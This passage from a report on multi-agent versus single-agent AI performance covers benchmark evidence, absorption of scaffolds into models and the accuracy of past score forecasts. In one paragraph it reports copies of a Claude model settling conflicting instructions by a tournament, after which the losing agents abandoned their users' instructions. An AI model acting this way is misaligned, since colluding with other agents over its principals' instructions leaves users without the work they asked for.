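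SWE-bench Pro also has faulty tasks. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation to use it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks among the 731, and human engineers identified 249. Many have tests that require details missing from the instructions, while others have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass.

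If 30% of the tasks are broken, 512 are sound. Fable 5 solved about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Blitzy, which scored 84.95%, must have passed at least 109. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. In others, the system may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original code. Fugu Ultra's lead of 33 tasks over Opus 4.8 is small compared with the roughly 219 broken tasks, and without results for each task, nobody can tell how much of that lead comes from broken ones.

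### Why a forecaster may still count the published score

Someone forecasting published scores can object that most of these corrections don't apply to the forecast. If the question is whether any multi-agent system will score above 97% on a benchmark by 1 March, then extra computing, a well-tuned harness and a lucky run all make a yes more likely. Past systems had the same help, so a base rate from published scores already includes it, and subtracting it would make the forecast too low. Migdał and Grabowski make a similar point about customers, who care about the result, not whether the model or the harness produced it.

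This objection is right for questions where any published score counts. The corrections matter when the rules are stricter, such as a fixed harness, a cost limit or an independent test. A forecaster who expects a multi-agent team to win by two points should be much less confident if both sides must use the same harness, because that change alone could reverse the result. The source of the scores matters too, since a question that relied on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard would have left out Blitzy's 86.8%.

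## Does the advantage shrink as single models get stronger?

On short coding and reasoning tasks, teams gain less with newer models than they did with older ones, and only part of the decline is due to scores nearing their ceiling. On projects that would take one agent months, teams of up to a thousand agents have produced impressive results, but their developers didn't test one agent alone on the same job. AI labs now train models to delegate, and they also sell their own teams of agents, which leaves outside developers less to add. A base rate drawn mostly from 2024 and 2025 could therefore be misleading.

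### Older and newer models in the same teams

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, tested nine multi-agent frameworks on tasks such as coding, mathematics and travel planning. For three benchmarks, they used the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash to remeasure the gains that the frameworks' developers had reported with older OpenAI models.

| Benchmark | Older model, alone and in a team | Share of errors removed | Gemini 2.0 Flash, alone and in a team | Share of errors removed |
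|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 67.0%, 87.7% | 63% | 90.2%, 93.2% | 31% |
| MBPP (basic Python problems) | 52.2%, 68.2% | 33% | 79.6%, 80.8% | 6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77%, 85% | 35% | 93.8%, 94.6% | 13% |

With stronger models, the gains from using multi-agent teams fell from 8–21 points to 1–3 points. Stronger models leave fewer errors to fix, but the teams also fixed a smaller share of the errors that remained.

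Some of the decline is probably because older results overstated the advantage. The team's gain on HumanEval would have been under eight points if the baseline had been the 80% that GPT-4 alone scored in the Reflexion study, instead of 67.0%. Gao and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the original gain from Self-Collaboration, the framework used on MBPP, so they rewrote its prompts and dropped one of its three agents.

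Their own runs are better evidence because they used the same team design with several models. On the coding tests, one agent analyses the problem and another writes the program. On AIME, three agents solve each competition problem and discuss their answers over two rounds.

| Model | DS-1000 (data science), alone and in a team | BigCodeBench (programming), alone and in a team | AIME problems solved out of 60, alone and in a team |
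|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 14.1%, 25.3% | 34.6%, 27.4% | 1, 2 |
| Llama 70B | 25.0%, 47.7% | – | 4, 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.2%, 44.9% | – | 0, 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26.1%, 35.6% | 38.9%, 27.5% | 10, 13 |
| GPT-4o | 50.4%, 47.3% | 50.3%, 47.5% | 8, 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.9%, 62.3% | 47.4%, 46.0% | 15, 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 53, 55 |

On DS-1000, the four weaker models gained between 9 and 23 points from the team, while the two stronger ones lost up to three points. Working alone, those two failed 37% and 50% of the problems, so they had plenty of room to improve. These results fit Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb that teams help less once a single agent scores above about 45%.

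On BigCodeBench, however, the team made every model worse, and the weaker models lost the most points. The team raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by 9.5 points on DS-1000 and lowered it by 11.3 on BigCodeBench. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it lowered the scores by only 0.6 and 1.4 points. A better programmer seems to rely less on the analyst's advice, whether the advice is good or bad. When Gao and colleagues shortened or removed the analyst's message, the newer Gemini models still did well.

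On AIME, the gain from working in a team first grew and then shrank as models got stronger. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved eight more problems in a team, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two more. But 2.5 Pro had missed only seven on its own, so the team fixed a larger share of its errors than of any other model's. Two problems are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that discussion had stopped helping with hard mathematics. However, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gao and colleagues' default model, the team processed about 220 times as many input tokens as a single agent and generated 11 times as many output tokens.

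*PACE* gives a formula for when discussion should stop helping. Suppose that in each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer abandons it with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents is right before the round, that share changes by

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*,

which is negative whenever *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* at 30% and *b* at 10%, the threshold is 75%. Agents that are right 60% of the time gain six points from a round, and agents that are right 90% of the time lose six.

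Better models may also be harder to talk out of a right answer. If *b* falls to 2%, the threshold rises to about 94%, and the agents at 90% gain a point. So whether discussion hurts stronger models depends on whether they get better at defending right answers as quickly as they get more accurate.

### Fifty web applications

The models in Gao and colleagues' study are now old. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (9 October 2026) covers two much newer ones, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each built 50 complete web applications from written specifications, alone and as the leader of a team, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. Other agents tested the applications by clicking through them in a browser. The score is the average share of these tests that an application passed.

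A team's leader could run up to five subagents at once. Its instructions were to split the work into independent parts, delegate them, then combine and check the results. The table shows scores, mean costs and median times, with 95% intervals for the change in score.

| Model and effort | Score alone | Score in a team | Change (95% interval) | Cost per application, alone and in a team | Minutes, alone and in a team |
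|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | $1.22, $3.07 | 12.4, 11.9 |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | $4.82, $8.54 | 38.4, 27.6 |
| Opus, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | $4.08, $9.10 | 20.3, 26.6 |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | $23.77, $122 | 74.7, 174.1 |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and only Sol at medium effort improved significantly with a team (p = 0.005). Raising Sol's effort to the maximum added 11.4 points, compared with 7.3 from giving it a team. But the extra effort cost $3.60 per application and the team cost $1.85, so the team gained slightly more per dollar. The team also finished in a third of the time.

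The weakest single agent gained the most from a team, which fits Gao and colleagues' results, but the evidence for a trend is weak. Sol's gain fell from 7.3 to 1.4 points, about the smallest drop we could distinguish from chance. Opus at maximum effort gained 3.4 points from a high starting score, and the interval for that gain includes values above Sol's 7.3. With 50 applications and one run per setup, the test can't show that teams of the best models gain nothing.

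The two models also ran their teams differently. Sol split each application among parallel subagents within minutes and tested the result itself. Opus usually wrote out how the parts should fit together first, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves, which is why its teams took longer than one agent. Most of the extra cost came from each subagent rereading the specification and its own history at every step. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for Opus alone.

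OpenAI measured similar gains for "ultra", GPT-5.6's four-agent setting. Ultra scored three points higher than the single agent on Terminal-Bench. It also raised the score from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, a web research test, and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, a security test. Across the three tests, ultra made 11 to 28% fewer errors than the single agent, using a larger token budget.

### How laboratories absorb scaffolds

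When developers find that a model works better with an addition such as a planner or a reviewer, laboratories can train the next model to do the same thing without it, which is called absorption. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes the first multi-agent systems as unchanged models organized into teams by prompts and hand-written rules. In one of them, ChatDev, copies of a model played a software company's chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester.

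Planning was one of the first jobs that single models took over from multi-agent systems. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 write a plan as part of their reasoning, follow it and change it when necessary. Gao and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone with older runs of ChatDev, a multi-agent system that simulates a software company, on 30 small software projects such as a chess game and a budget tracker. Gemini completed 24, and ChatDev completed 10. The newer model's general ability probably explains much of the gap, since an example from the ChatDev runs used GPT-4o.

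A laboratory can also transfer a team's abilities directly to a single model through distillation, which means training the model on the team's outputs. *AgentArk* (2026) tries to do this with a multi-agent system.

Developers next built delegation into their models and tools. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* had predicted in August 2025 that teams coordinated by elaborate prompts would not last. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 has an "agent swarm" mode that splits a task among up to 100 subagents, and K2.6 raised the limit to 300. OpenAI lets developers turn on a multi-agent feature in which GPT-5.6 runs several subagents and combines their work within one request. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude can write a short program that starts many subagents. The program also chooses which model each subagent uses, according to Anthropic's *A harness for every task*.

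Some evidence suggests that teamwork needs its own training. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared 41 open models from several generations. Among Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters, average accuracy on ordinary tests rose from 23% in the first generation to 64% in the third. On questions about coordinating with a partner in simple games, models of that size stayed between 20 and 35% for most of the same period. Answering questions about games is very different from building software together, but the results suggest that improving a model doesn't automatically make it better at working with others.

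Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a related weakness in the company's own models. Agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but do worse as equals with separate goals. A LessWrong post about the paper adds that Claude Mythos 5 coordinated much better than earlier models. In one scenario, several copies had conflicting instructions for the same codebase. They held a tournament to decide whose version to keep, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. That settled the conflict, but probably not in a way those users would have wanted.

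Teams with fixed roles have held up worst. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent, using GPT-4.1 and the same tools for all of them. One roughly matched the single agent, and the other five trailed it by 2.6 to 11.3 points. In a separate test on GAIA, a system that organised its work as it went scored 66.7%, more than 20 points above the best fixed team. Much of that lead may come from the model, because the system used Claude and those it was compared with didn't.

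### What absorption does to the forecast

Native teams make it harder to tell whether a multi-agent system has beaten the best single model, because a native team's score can count for either side, depending on how the laboratory reports it. This ambiguity will probably become more common. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises the model as the company's "strongest lead agent", able to coordinate more than a thousand subagents. A forecaster has to know whether the laboratory measured a score with subagents on. Forecasting questions can avoid the problem by specifying how to count scores from a laboratory's own team mode.

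Older results overstate how much developers outside the labs can now improve on single models. In 2024, labs had tested their models in simple scaffolds, so outsiders could gain several points by adding better tools or a second attempt. Today's models already come with many of those improvements, so the same work gains less.

But laboratories have little reason to absorb everything. Their team modes use their own models, while an outsider can combine models from rival companies, as Sakana AI does with Fugu. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) gives a practical reason to combine models. Different models each found a different share of the bugs in the same code, so the company uses one model to search and another to check the findings. Cloudflare also needs to run hundreds of separate investigations and carry their results over from one run to the next, which it found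 a model's built-in subagents couldn't do.

### Projects too large for one agent

The best evidence that the advantage doesn't shrink across the board comes from much larger jobs. Anthropic considers a single context highly effective for many coding tasks but says it can break down on long ones with many parallel parts. That is consistent with Tran and Kiela's finding that, except in tests with very small token budgets, single agents lost to teams only when their context was badly damaged.

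In July 2026 the code editor company Cursor had teams of agents rebuild the database program SQLite in Rust. The agents got the 835-page manual, but no source code, tests or internet access. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how planners, who wrote no code, split the goal into smaller and smaller tasks for workers to carry out without doing any planning. A neutral agent settled conflicts between edits, and the planners recorded their decisions in shared documents so that two of them wouldn't design the same part differently.

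The agents didn't know about the test suite, which contained millions of database queries, but every version of the new system eventually passed all of it. The cost ranged from $1,339, with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and a cheaper model as worker, to $20,057, with Claude Fable 5 in both roles.

Cursor compared this system with its own earlier swarm, not with a single agent. In one pair of runs, the earlier swarm produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits and the new one fewer than 1,000. The experiment shows that organisation matters a great deal within a team, but not how far one agent would have got. The models had probably seen SQLite's public source code in training.

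In Anthropic's largest runs, agents tried to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995. In September 2026, dozens of agents finished the Lean proof in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. They relied on Prove2Me, an outside platform that tracked which statements remained to be proved. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group, reports that the proof involved 29,500 intermediate theorems and that earlier attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of the project and repeated each other's work.

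Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents did it again without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead agent and 999 helpers using an ordinary database to claim tasks and share notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the earlier effort, and produced a proof a seventh as long.

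The second run had an easier start because Anthropic gave the agents a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas from the September proof. It also used a newer model. Still, absorption had made the outsiders' scaffold that rescued the first attempt unnecessary. The agents continued to divide the work, in a larger team than ever.

A job of this size may require a team simply because one agent would take too long. If all 1,000 agents worked throughout, they worked a total of 28,700 hours, which would take one agent more than three years at the same speed. Some of that work was surely duplicated or wasted, so a single agent might need much less time, but it would still be very unlikely to finish within any benchmark's time limit.

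The advantage can disappear on large jobs too when the budget is equal. In a test by Anthropic, summarised in Le Fil IA's *Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026), a single agent found at most 27 of 70 bugs hidden in a codebase, while a large team consistently found 66. But in another set of Anthropic results, described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, swarms and individual agents found similar numbers of security flaws for the same number of tokens. A team's main contribution to a search for bugs may be that it can use a large number of tokens quickly.

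### Cognition's change of view

In June 2025 Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, advised developers not to build multi-agent systems. When several agents write code at the same time, each makes small decisions about style or unusual cases, and these decisions clash. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports that some kinds of team now work, as long as only one agent writes and the others advise.

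The clearest success is a reviewer that is given no information about how the code was written. It finds an average of two bugs in each change Devin proposes, about 58% of them serious. Yan thinks the reviewer does well because it starts with a short, clean context, while the coding agent's context has filled up over hours of work.

Cognition also had a cheaper model consult a stronger one. This worked poorly when the cheaper model was Cognition's own SWE-1.5, which was bad at choosing when to ask for advice and what to ask. The same setup worked well between Claude and GPT models, because each could hand off the parts that the other did better. This is a reason to doubt that teams become useless as models improve, since the setup worked well only when all the models were strong.

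Yan's change of mind is limited. Yan still calls unstructured swarms "mostly a distraction" and points out that the famous demonstrations had goals that are easy to check. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, for example, 16 agents wrote a compiler that can build the Linux operating system, at a cost of about $20,000. Most commercial software has no goal that is so easy to check. This objection matters less for forecasting benchmark results, because benchmarks have clear success criteria by design, although the agents often can't see the tests.

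### Short tasks and long ones

Outside systems' leads over the best single models shrank as models improved on SWE-bench, then grew again when developers moved to the harder SWE-bench Pro. This suggests that teams aren't losing their advantage everywhere. Between October 2024 and January 2025, the record entries on SWE-bench beat the best model on sale by 4 to 16 points. From March to August 2025, they led by 1 to 4 points. On SWE-bench Pro in 2026, Blitzy led first by 8.8 points and later by more than four. However, Blitzy is a single company, and most outside systems did far worse.

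The evidence suggests that the multi-agent advantage is shrinking on short tasks but lasting on longer ones. Gao and colleagues provide strong support for the decline on short tasks, and Vals AI provides weaker support. The claim about longer tasks depends on demonstrations without a single-agent comparison and on Zenith's first place on FrontierSWE, although a plain single-agent loop had come close to Zenith in an earlier test.

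Single agents can also work on a task for longer than they used to. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a Cognition employee named Alberti recalls that before Fable, agents could stay on a task for a few minutes or perhaps an hour. On FrontierSWE, Fable 5 often worked for nearly 20 hours. A team that wins today because a single agent gets off track after a few hours could lose that advantage with the next model. The advantage of having a thousand agents work at once should last longer, but few current benchmarks have tasks large enough to benefit from it. GPQA questions and most SWE-bench Verified tasks are short, so forecasts for those benchmarks should weight recent cases more heavily than those from 2024.

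## How well did earlier forecasts of benchmark scores do?

In late 2024 and early 2025, several forecasts put the best SWE-bench Verified score at 85 to 88% by mid-2025 or around the end of that year. The best single model of 2025 scored 80.9%. A separate forecast put models in a simple scaffold at 54%, but they reached about 77%. Forecasters overestimated the gains from elaborate scaffolds and underestimated the gains from new models.

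### Simple and elaborate scaffolds

The 54% forecast comes from Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They use "elicitation" to mean improving a model's performance through better scaffolds, tools and prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in their simple scaffold, while CodeStory's best-of-n system had reached 62.2% with the same model. They therefore made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation.

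Their method has two steps. It begins with Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. Pimpale and colleagues took the models that had the highest rating when they came out and fitted a straight line to their release dates:

*z* = *cx* + *d*,

where *x* is the date and *z* the rating. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score:

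*y* = σ(*az* + *b*), with σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*)).

Suppose the top rating rises by 120 points a year and each point adds 0.01 to the input to σ. If today's best model solves 50% of the tasks, next year's would solve 77% and the following year's 92%. The gains shrink as the score approaches 100%.

The low forecast used a curve fitted to 17 models in a simple scaffold, which had a command line, a Python tool, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The high forecast added the best public leaderboard results. Almost all of those results came from other scaffolds, so the high curve reflects progress in both models and scaffolds.

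Pimpale and colleagues had tested this method and five others on older data from 38 models. Its typical error for record-setting models was 9.5 percentage points, the second lowest of the six. The most accurate method needed results from several benchmarks, which many leading models lack. Some of the tests used forecasts only two months ahead, so they were weak evidence of how accurate a forecast for the following year would be.

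| Forecast for SWE-bench Verified | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8%, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Best scaffold, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.5; 86.8%, Blitzy |
| Date of 90%, best scaffold | March 2026 (95% interval: October 2025 to September 2027) | April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview |
| Date of 90%, simple scaffold | January 2028 | by September 2026, Claude Opus 5 |

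The high forecast did well. It was six points too high for single models but almost exactly right if Blitzy's multi-agent score counts, and it predicted a score of 90% about a month too early.

The low forecast missed by 23 points. Its date for 90% was at least 16 months too late, since Vals AI's archived SWE-bench Verified results list Opus 5 at 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent on 1 September 2026. That scaffold is even simpler than the one Pimpale and colleagues used, though their limit of 50 messages may have lowered their scores. A likelier cause of the miss is that they fitted the curves mostly to models from before laboratories trained models to reason at length, which they warned might make the forecasts too cautious.

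The forecasts implied that the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds would grow slightly, from 29 points to 33. Instead, it shrank to between four and ten points, depending on whether Blitzy is included. In April 2026, Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (Score)* listed Opus 4.5 in three scaffolds, with scores of 74.6%, 76.2% and 77.1%.

Stronger models don't always depend less on scaffolds. Before running the GAIA experiment, Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but on the harder tasks the strongest Claude model gained the most from a structured one. The shrinking gains from better scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified may be partly particular to that benchmark, where laboratories were training hard and faulty tasks limited what a better scaffold could add.

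### Converting a scaffold's gain into time

Anyone forecasting how long a scaffold's lead will last has to turn percentage points into months. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, supply part of the conversion. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without the scaffold. The calculation has four steps:

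1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*.
2. Measure the score *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute, with the scaffold added.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that would bring a model to *p*\* without the scaffold.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Davidson and colleagues relied only on published results, so they could often give only a minimum estimate of the gain from a scaffold. For example, if a model with a scaffold beats a plain model trained with ten times the compute, the scaffold's gain is equivalent to at least a tenfold increase in training compute.

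One example is LATS, an agent that searches through many solutions, rates them as it goes and reflects on failed attempts. On HumanEval its gain was more than 10, and it cost about 80 times as much to run as the plain model. Another is a best-of-n system for mathematics problems, which generates 100 solutions and submits the one that a trained checker rates highest. Its gain was more than 26, at about 200 times the running cost.

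The LATS figure compares the agent with a model that simply received a few solved examples. Plain retrying matched the best agents in Kapoor and colleagues' HumanEval tests, so much of the tenfold gain probably came from having several attempts.

To convert a compute gain into time, we need to know how fast models improve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute, which counts better training methods as well as more hardware, grows more than tenfold a year, or more than thirtyfold including improvements made after training. If models improve by a factor *g* each year, they take ln *G*/ln *g* years to match a gain of *G*. A tenfold gain therefore equals about 12 months of progress at the slower rate and eight at the faster one.

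An estimate based on compute-equivalent gain would have been close for HumanEval, where single models took about a year to pass Reflexion, but badly wrong for SWE-bench, where outside systems kept the lead for a median of 20 days. Compute-equivalent gain compares a system with the same model working alone, but how long a record lasts depends on the system's lead over the best model available, which is usually much smaller. Another outside system can also take the lead before a new model arrives.

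A forecaster can use the measure to estimate roughly how many months of model progress a scaffold is worth on one kind of task, but not to predict when somebody will build the scaffold, when the next model will come out, or whether the scaffold will still help that model. A trend in the gains would be useful, but Gundlach and colleagues didn't have enough data over time to say whether scaffolds have been improving.

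### AI Digest's survey and AI 2027

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. It received answers from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The table shows the outcomes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* next to Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for January 2026.

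| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues, low and high | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 54%, 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 55%, 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | – | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73, – | 1.13 |

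SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark whose scores the survey respondents overestimated, so they weren't too optimistic about AI in general. Some expected fast progress because laboratories were working specifically on this test. Others pointed out that scores tend to climb quickly through the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and is slightly puzzled that scores didn't come closer to 90%.

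Faulty tests are one possible reason, since OpenAI's audit implied that a system that solved only the sound tasks would score at most about 84%. Epoch AI estimates that fewer tasks are faulty and doubts that these tasks held scores to about 80%. In its own runs, 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model. A perfect selector choosing among those models' answers would therefore have scored 87%, slightly less than the median forecast of 88% for a single system.

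Some respondents expected labs to avoid publishing high Cybench scores that might suggest dangerous hacking ability. Others thought the benchmark's tasks were too hard for quick progress and paid little attention to the trend.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, made the bolder forecast in April 2025 that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, compares this with 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, only 2.5 points above the starting score of 72%. EPAM's system, an outside entry, had 76.8% that August, still about eight points short of the forecast. The AI Futures Project estimates that, across all the scenario's numerical predictions, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

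### Whether parallel attempts count

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, judged the same prediction much more favourably. It compared the 85% with Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 82%, published on 29 September, and concluded that the scenario was only weeks behind. Anthropic obtained the 82% by having the model make many attempts and using a scoring model to choose among the patches. With a single attempt, Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%.

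A commenter objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many attempts the 82% had required, so the attempts might have cost more than paying a person to do the work. The commenter added that the scoring model might fail on code from other projects. When *AI 2027* came out, Anthropic had already published a many-attempt score of 70.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the best score on the public leaderboard was 65.4%. If parallel attempts counted, the forecast should start from 70.3%. From there, scores had to rise by about three points a month to reach 85% on time, but they rose by two. The post's writer replied that benchmarks measure what a system can do, not what it costs, and that no amount of money could have bought such a score a year earlier.

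The choice of scores changes the result considerably:

| Scores counted | Start | Best by end of September 2025 | Share of the rise to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models, one attempt | 62.3% | 77.2% | 66% |
| Claude models, many attempts | 70.3% | 82.0% | 80% |
| Any single attempt, from AI Futures Project's start | 72% | 77.2% | 40% |
| Any published system, from the same start | 72% | 86.8% (Blitzy) | all of it |

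*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% for "coding agents", a term that could describe any of these systems. The prediction came true about two months late if Blitzy counts, but no other system reached 85% until April 2026.

AI Digest's survey had clearer rules. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, which uses the same rules, allows any scaffold but not pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts passes the hidden tests. The computing must also cost no more than a human's wages for the same work. A best-of-*n* system that selects its answer without the hidden tests could qualify, so these rules don't obviously exclude Sonnet 4.5's 82.0% or Blitzy's 86.8%. Counting Blitzy's score would have cut the survey's error from seven points to about one.

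Binksmith and colleagues excluded OpenAI's announced score of 71.7% for o3, saying it was the best of five attempts. Dean and Lifland also worked on *AI 2027*, whose starting score of 72% is probably the same o3 result. If that result did take five attempts, it wasn't a single-model record, and the released version of o3 would replace it in the earlier comparison with frontier models. Outsiders would then have matched six of the nine records on software tasks instead of five.

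### Prediction markets

Manifold is a site where people bet play money on questions, and the prices serve as probabilities. In October 2025 its traders gave a 59% chance that the best SWE-bench Verified score of the year would be between 75 and 85%, and 31% that it would be between 85 and 90%. The first range was correct because the question uses AI Digest's figure, which was 80.9%, rather than Blitzy's score, which fell in the second range.

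The cash version of the question can't be used to judge forecast accuracy. Manifold closed its cash markets early and split the payout across all the ranges on 12 February 2025, more than ten months before the answer was known.

The forecasting site Metaculus asked the same question in *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*. Its estimate in February 2025 was 77.3%, from only four forecasters. The last estimate shown is 81.8%, less than a point from the outcome. A late estimate is easier to get right, but even the early one was closer to the outcome than the survey's median.

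Manifold traders underestimated how fast scores would rise in 2026. In December 2025, they put the chance of 2026 at 41% on the question *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher*. By May, after Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, they had raised it to 82%. Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0% in June. Few people traded on this question, so its prices are weak evidence of what informed forecasters believed.

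Manifold's market on which company would lead at the end of 2025, *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025*, resolved to Anthropic. Only scores from AI laboratories' official press releases counted, so a multi-agent system could have won only if it was a laboratory's own. This excluded Blitzy, whatever its score.

The choice of scoring source may likewise decide a question that is still open. In May 2026, Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Pro score by Jan 1, 2027* (2025) had an expected score of 86% and gave an 83% chance of a score of at least 80%. The question resolves using Scale AI's leaderboard, where the best score was 61.5% when Morph (2026) checked in September. A collection of developers' published scores, however, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9%. Unless Scale adds much higher results before January, the question will resolve to a range that traders gave only a 3% chance, even though they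 were about right about how well the models would perform.

### Late scores and early ones

A forecast that misses by many percentage points may be only a few months off. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. The first model on sale to reach it was Claude Opus 4.7, about three months late, with a score of 87.6% listed by There's An AI For That on 16 April. By the same standard, the 85% forecast in *AI 2027* was reached about nine months late. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for simple scaffolds was too low. Mini-SWE-agent had reached 65% by July 2025, six months before the date for which they predicted 54%.

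Scores also rise in jumps, which a smooth curve can't capture. No model on sale beat Opus 4.5's 80.9% for almost five months. Then Opus 4.7 added nearly seven points, and Fable 5 added another seven within two months. A forecast can therefore look too high or too low depending on whether it is checked just before or just after a release. New models caused these jumps. Some forecasters had expected better scaffolds to raise scores between releases, but only Blitzy's met that expectation.

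Predicting the order of systems may be easier than predicting their scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) estimates full benchmark results from a subset of tasks. When a new scaffold appears, the estimates explain less than 65% of the variation in scores, but the predicted and actual rankings still have a correlation above 0.90. For example, a scaffold that added ten points to every model would make the score forecasts wrong but leave the ranking unchanged. However, changing the scaffold substantially reordered the models on most of the benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues examined. A high correlation across a whole list is also weak evidence that the forecast identifies the top system, because the top few are often only a point or two apart.

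## What probability should a forecast for the next one to six months start from?

Based on the record since 2023, when a single model leads a software benchmark, there is about a 64% chance that an outside system will pass the best model on sale at some point in the next three months. The chance that an outside system will be ahead on the last day of those three months is only about 44%, because a newer model may have retaken the lead by then. On GPQA Diamond, the two chances are 14% and 13%. Most forecasts for software benchmarks should now be below the 64% and 44% starting points, because the top scores are already high.

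These figures leave out the laboratories' own parallel modes, which would raise them a great deal.

### Overtaking rates and loss rates

The overtaking rate is the number of overtakings divided by the number of months in which a single model led. On software tasks, models on sale have held the top score eight times, for a total of 541 days, or 17.8 months. Outside systems ended six of the eight leads, so the rate is 6/17.8, or 0.34 a month.

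Two of the eight leads did not end in an overtaking. Claude Opus 4.5 was still ahead after 91 days, when the SWE-bench Verified series closed. Single models have led SWE-bench Pro for the 179 days since Claude Fable 5 came out, excluding an undated score from Blitzy. These 270 days count as observed time because an outside system could have taken the lead on any of them and none did. Without them, there would be six overtakings in 8.9 months, and the rate would double to 0.67 per month.

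The mathematics gives the same answer. Suppose overtakings happen at a constant rate λ. A lead that ends after time *s* has a likelihood of λe^(−λ*s*), and a lead that is still unbroken after time *u* has a likelihood of e^(−λ*u*). Multiplying these together for every lead gives

λ^*k* × e^(−λ*T*),

where *k* is the number of overtakings and *T* is the total time, including unfinished leads. This product is largest when λ = *k*/*T*.

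The loss rate is calculated the same way, from the months in which an outside system led. Outside systems were ahead of every model on sale for four stretches with known dates, which total 373 days, or 12.3 months. A new single model ended each stretch, so the loss rate is 4/12.3, or 0.33 a month. These stretches are much longer than the median lead of 20 days for one outside system because the lead often passed from one outside system to another.

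### "At any time before the date" and "on the date"

If a single model leads now, the chance that an outside system passes it at any time in the next *t* months is
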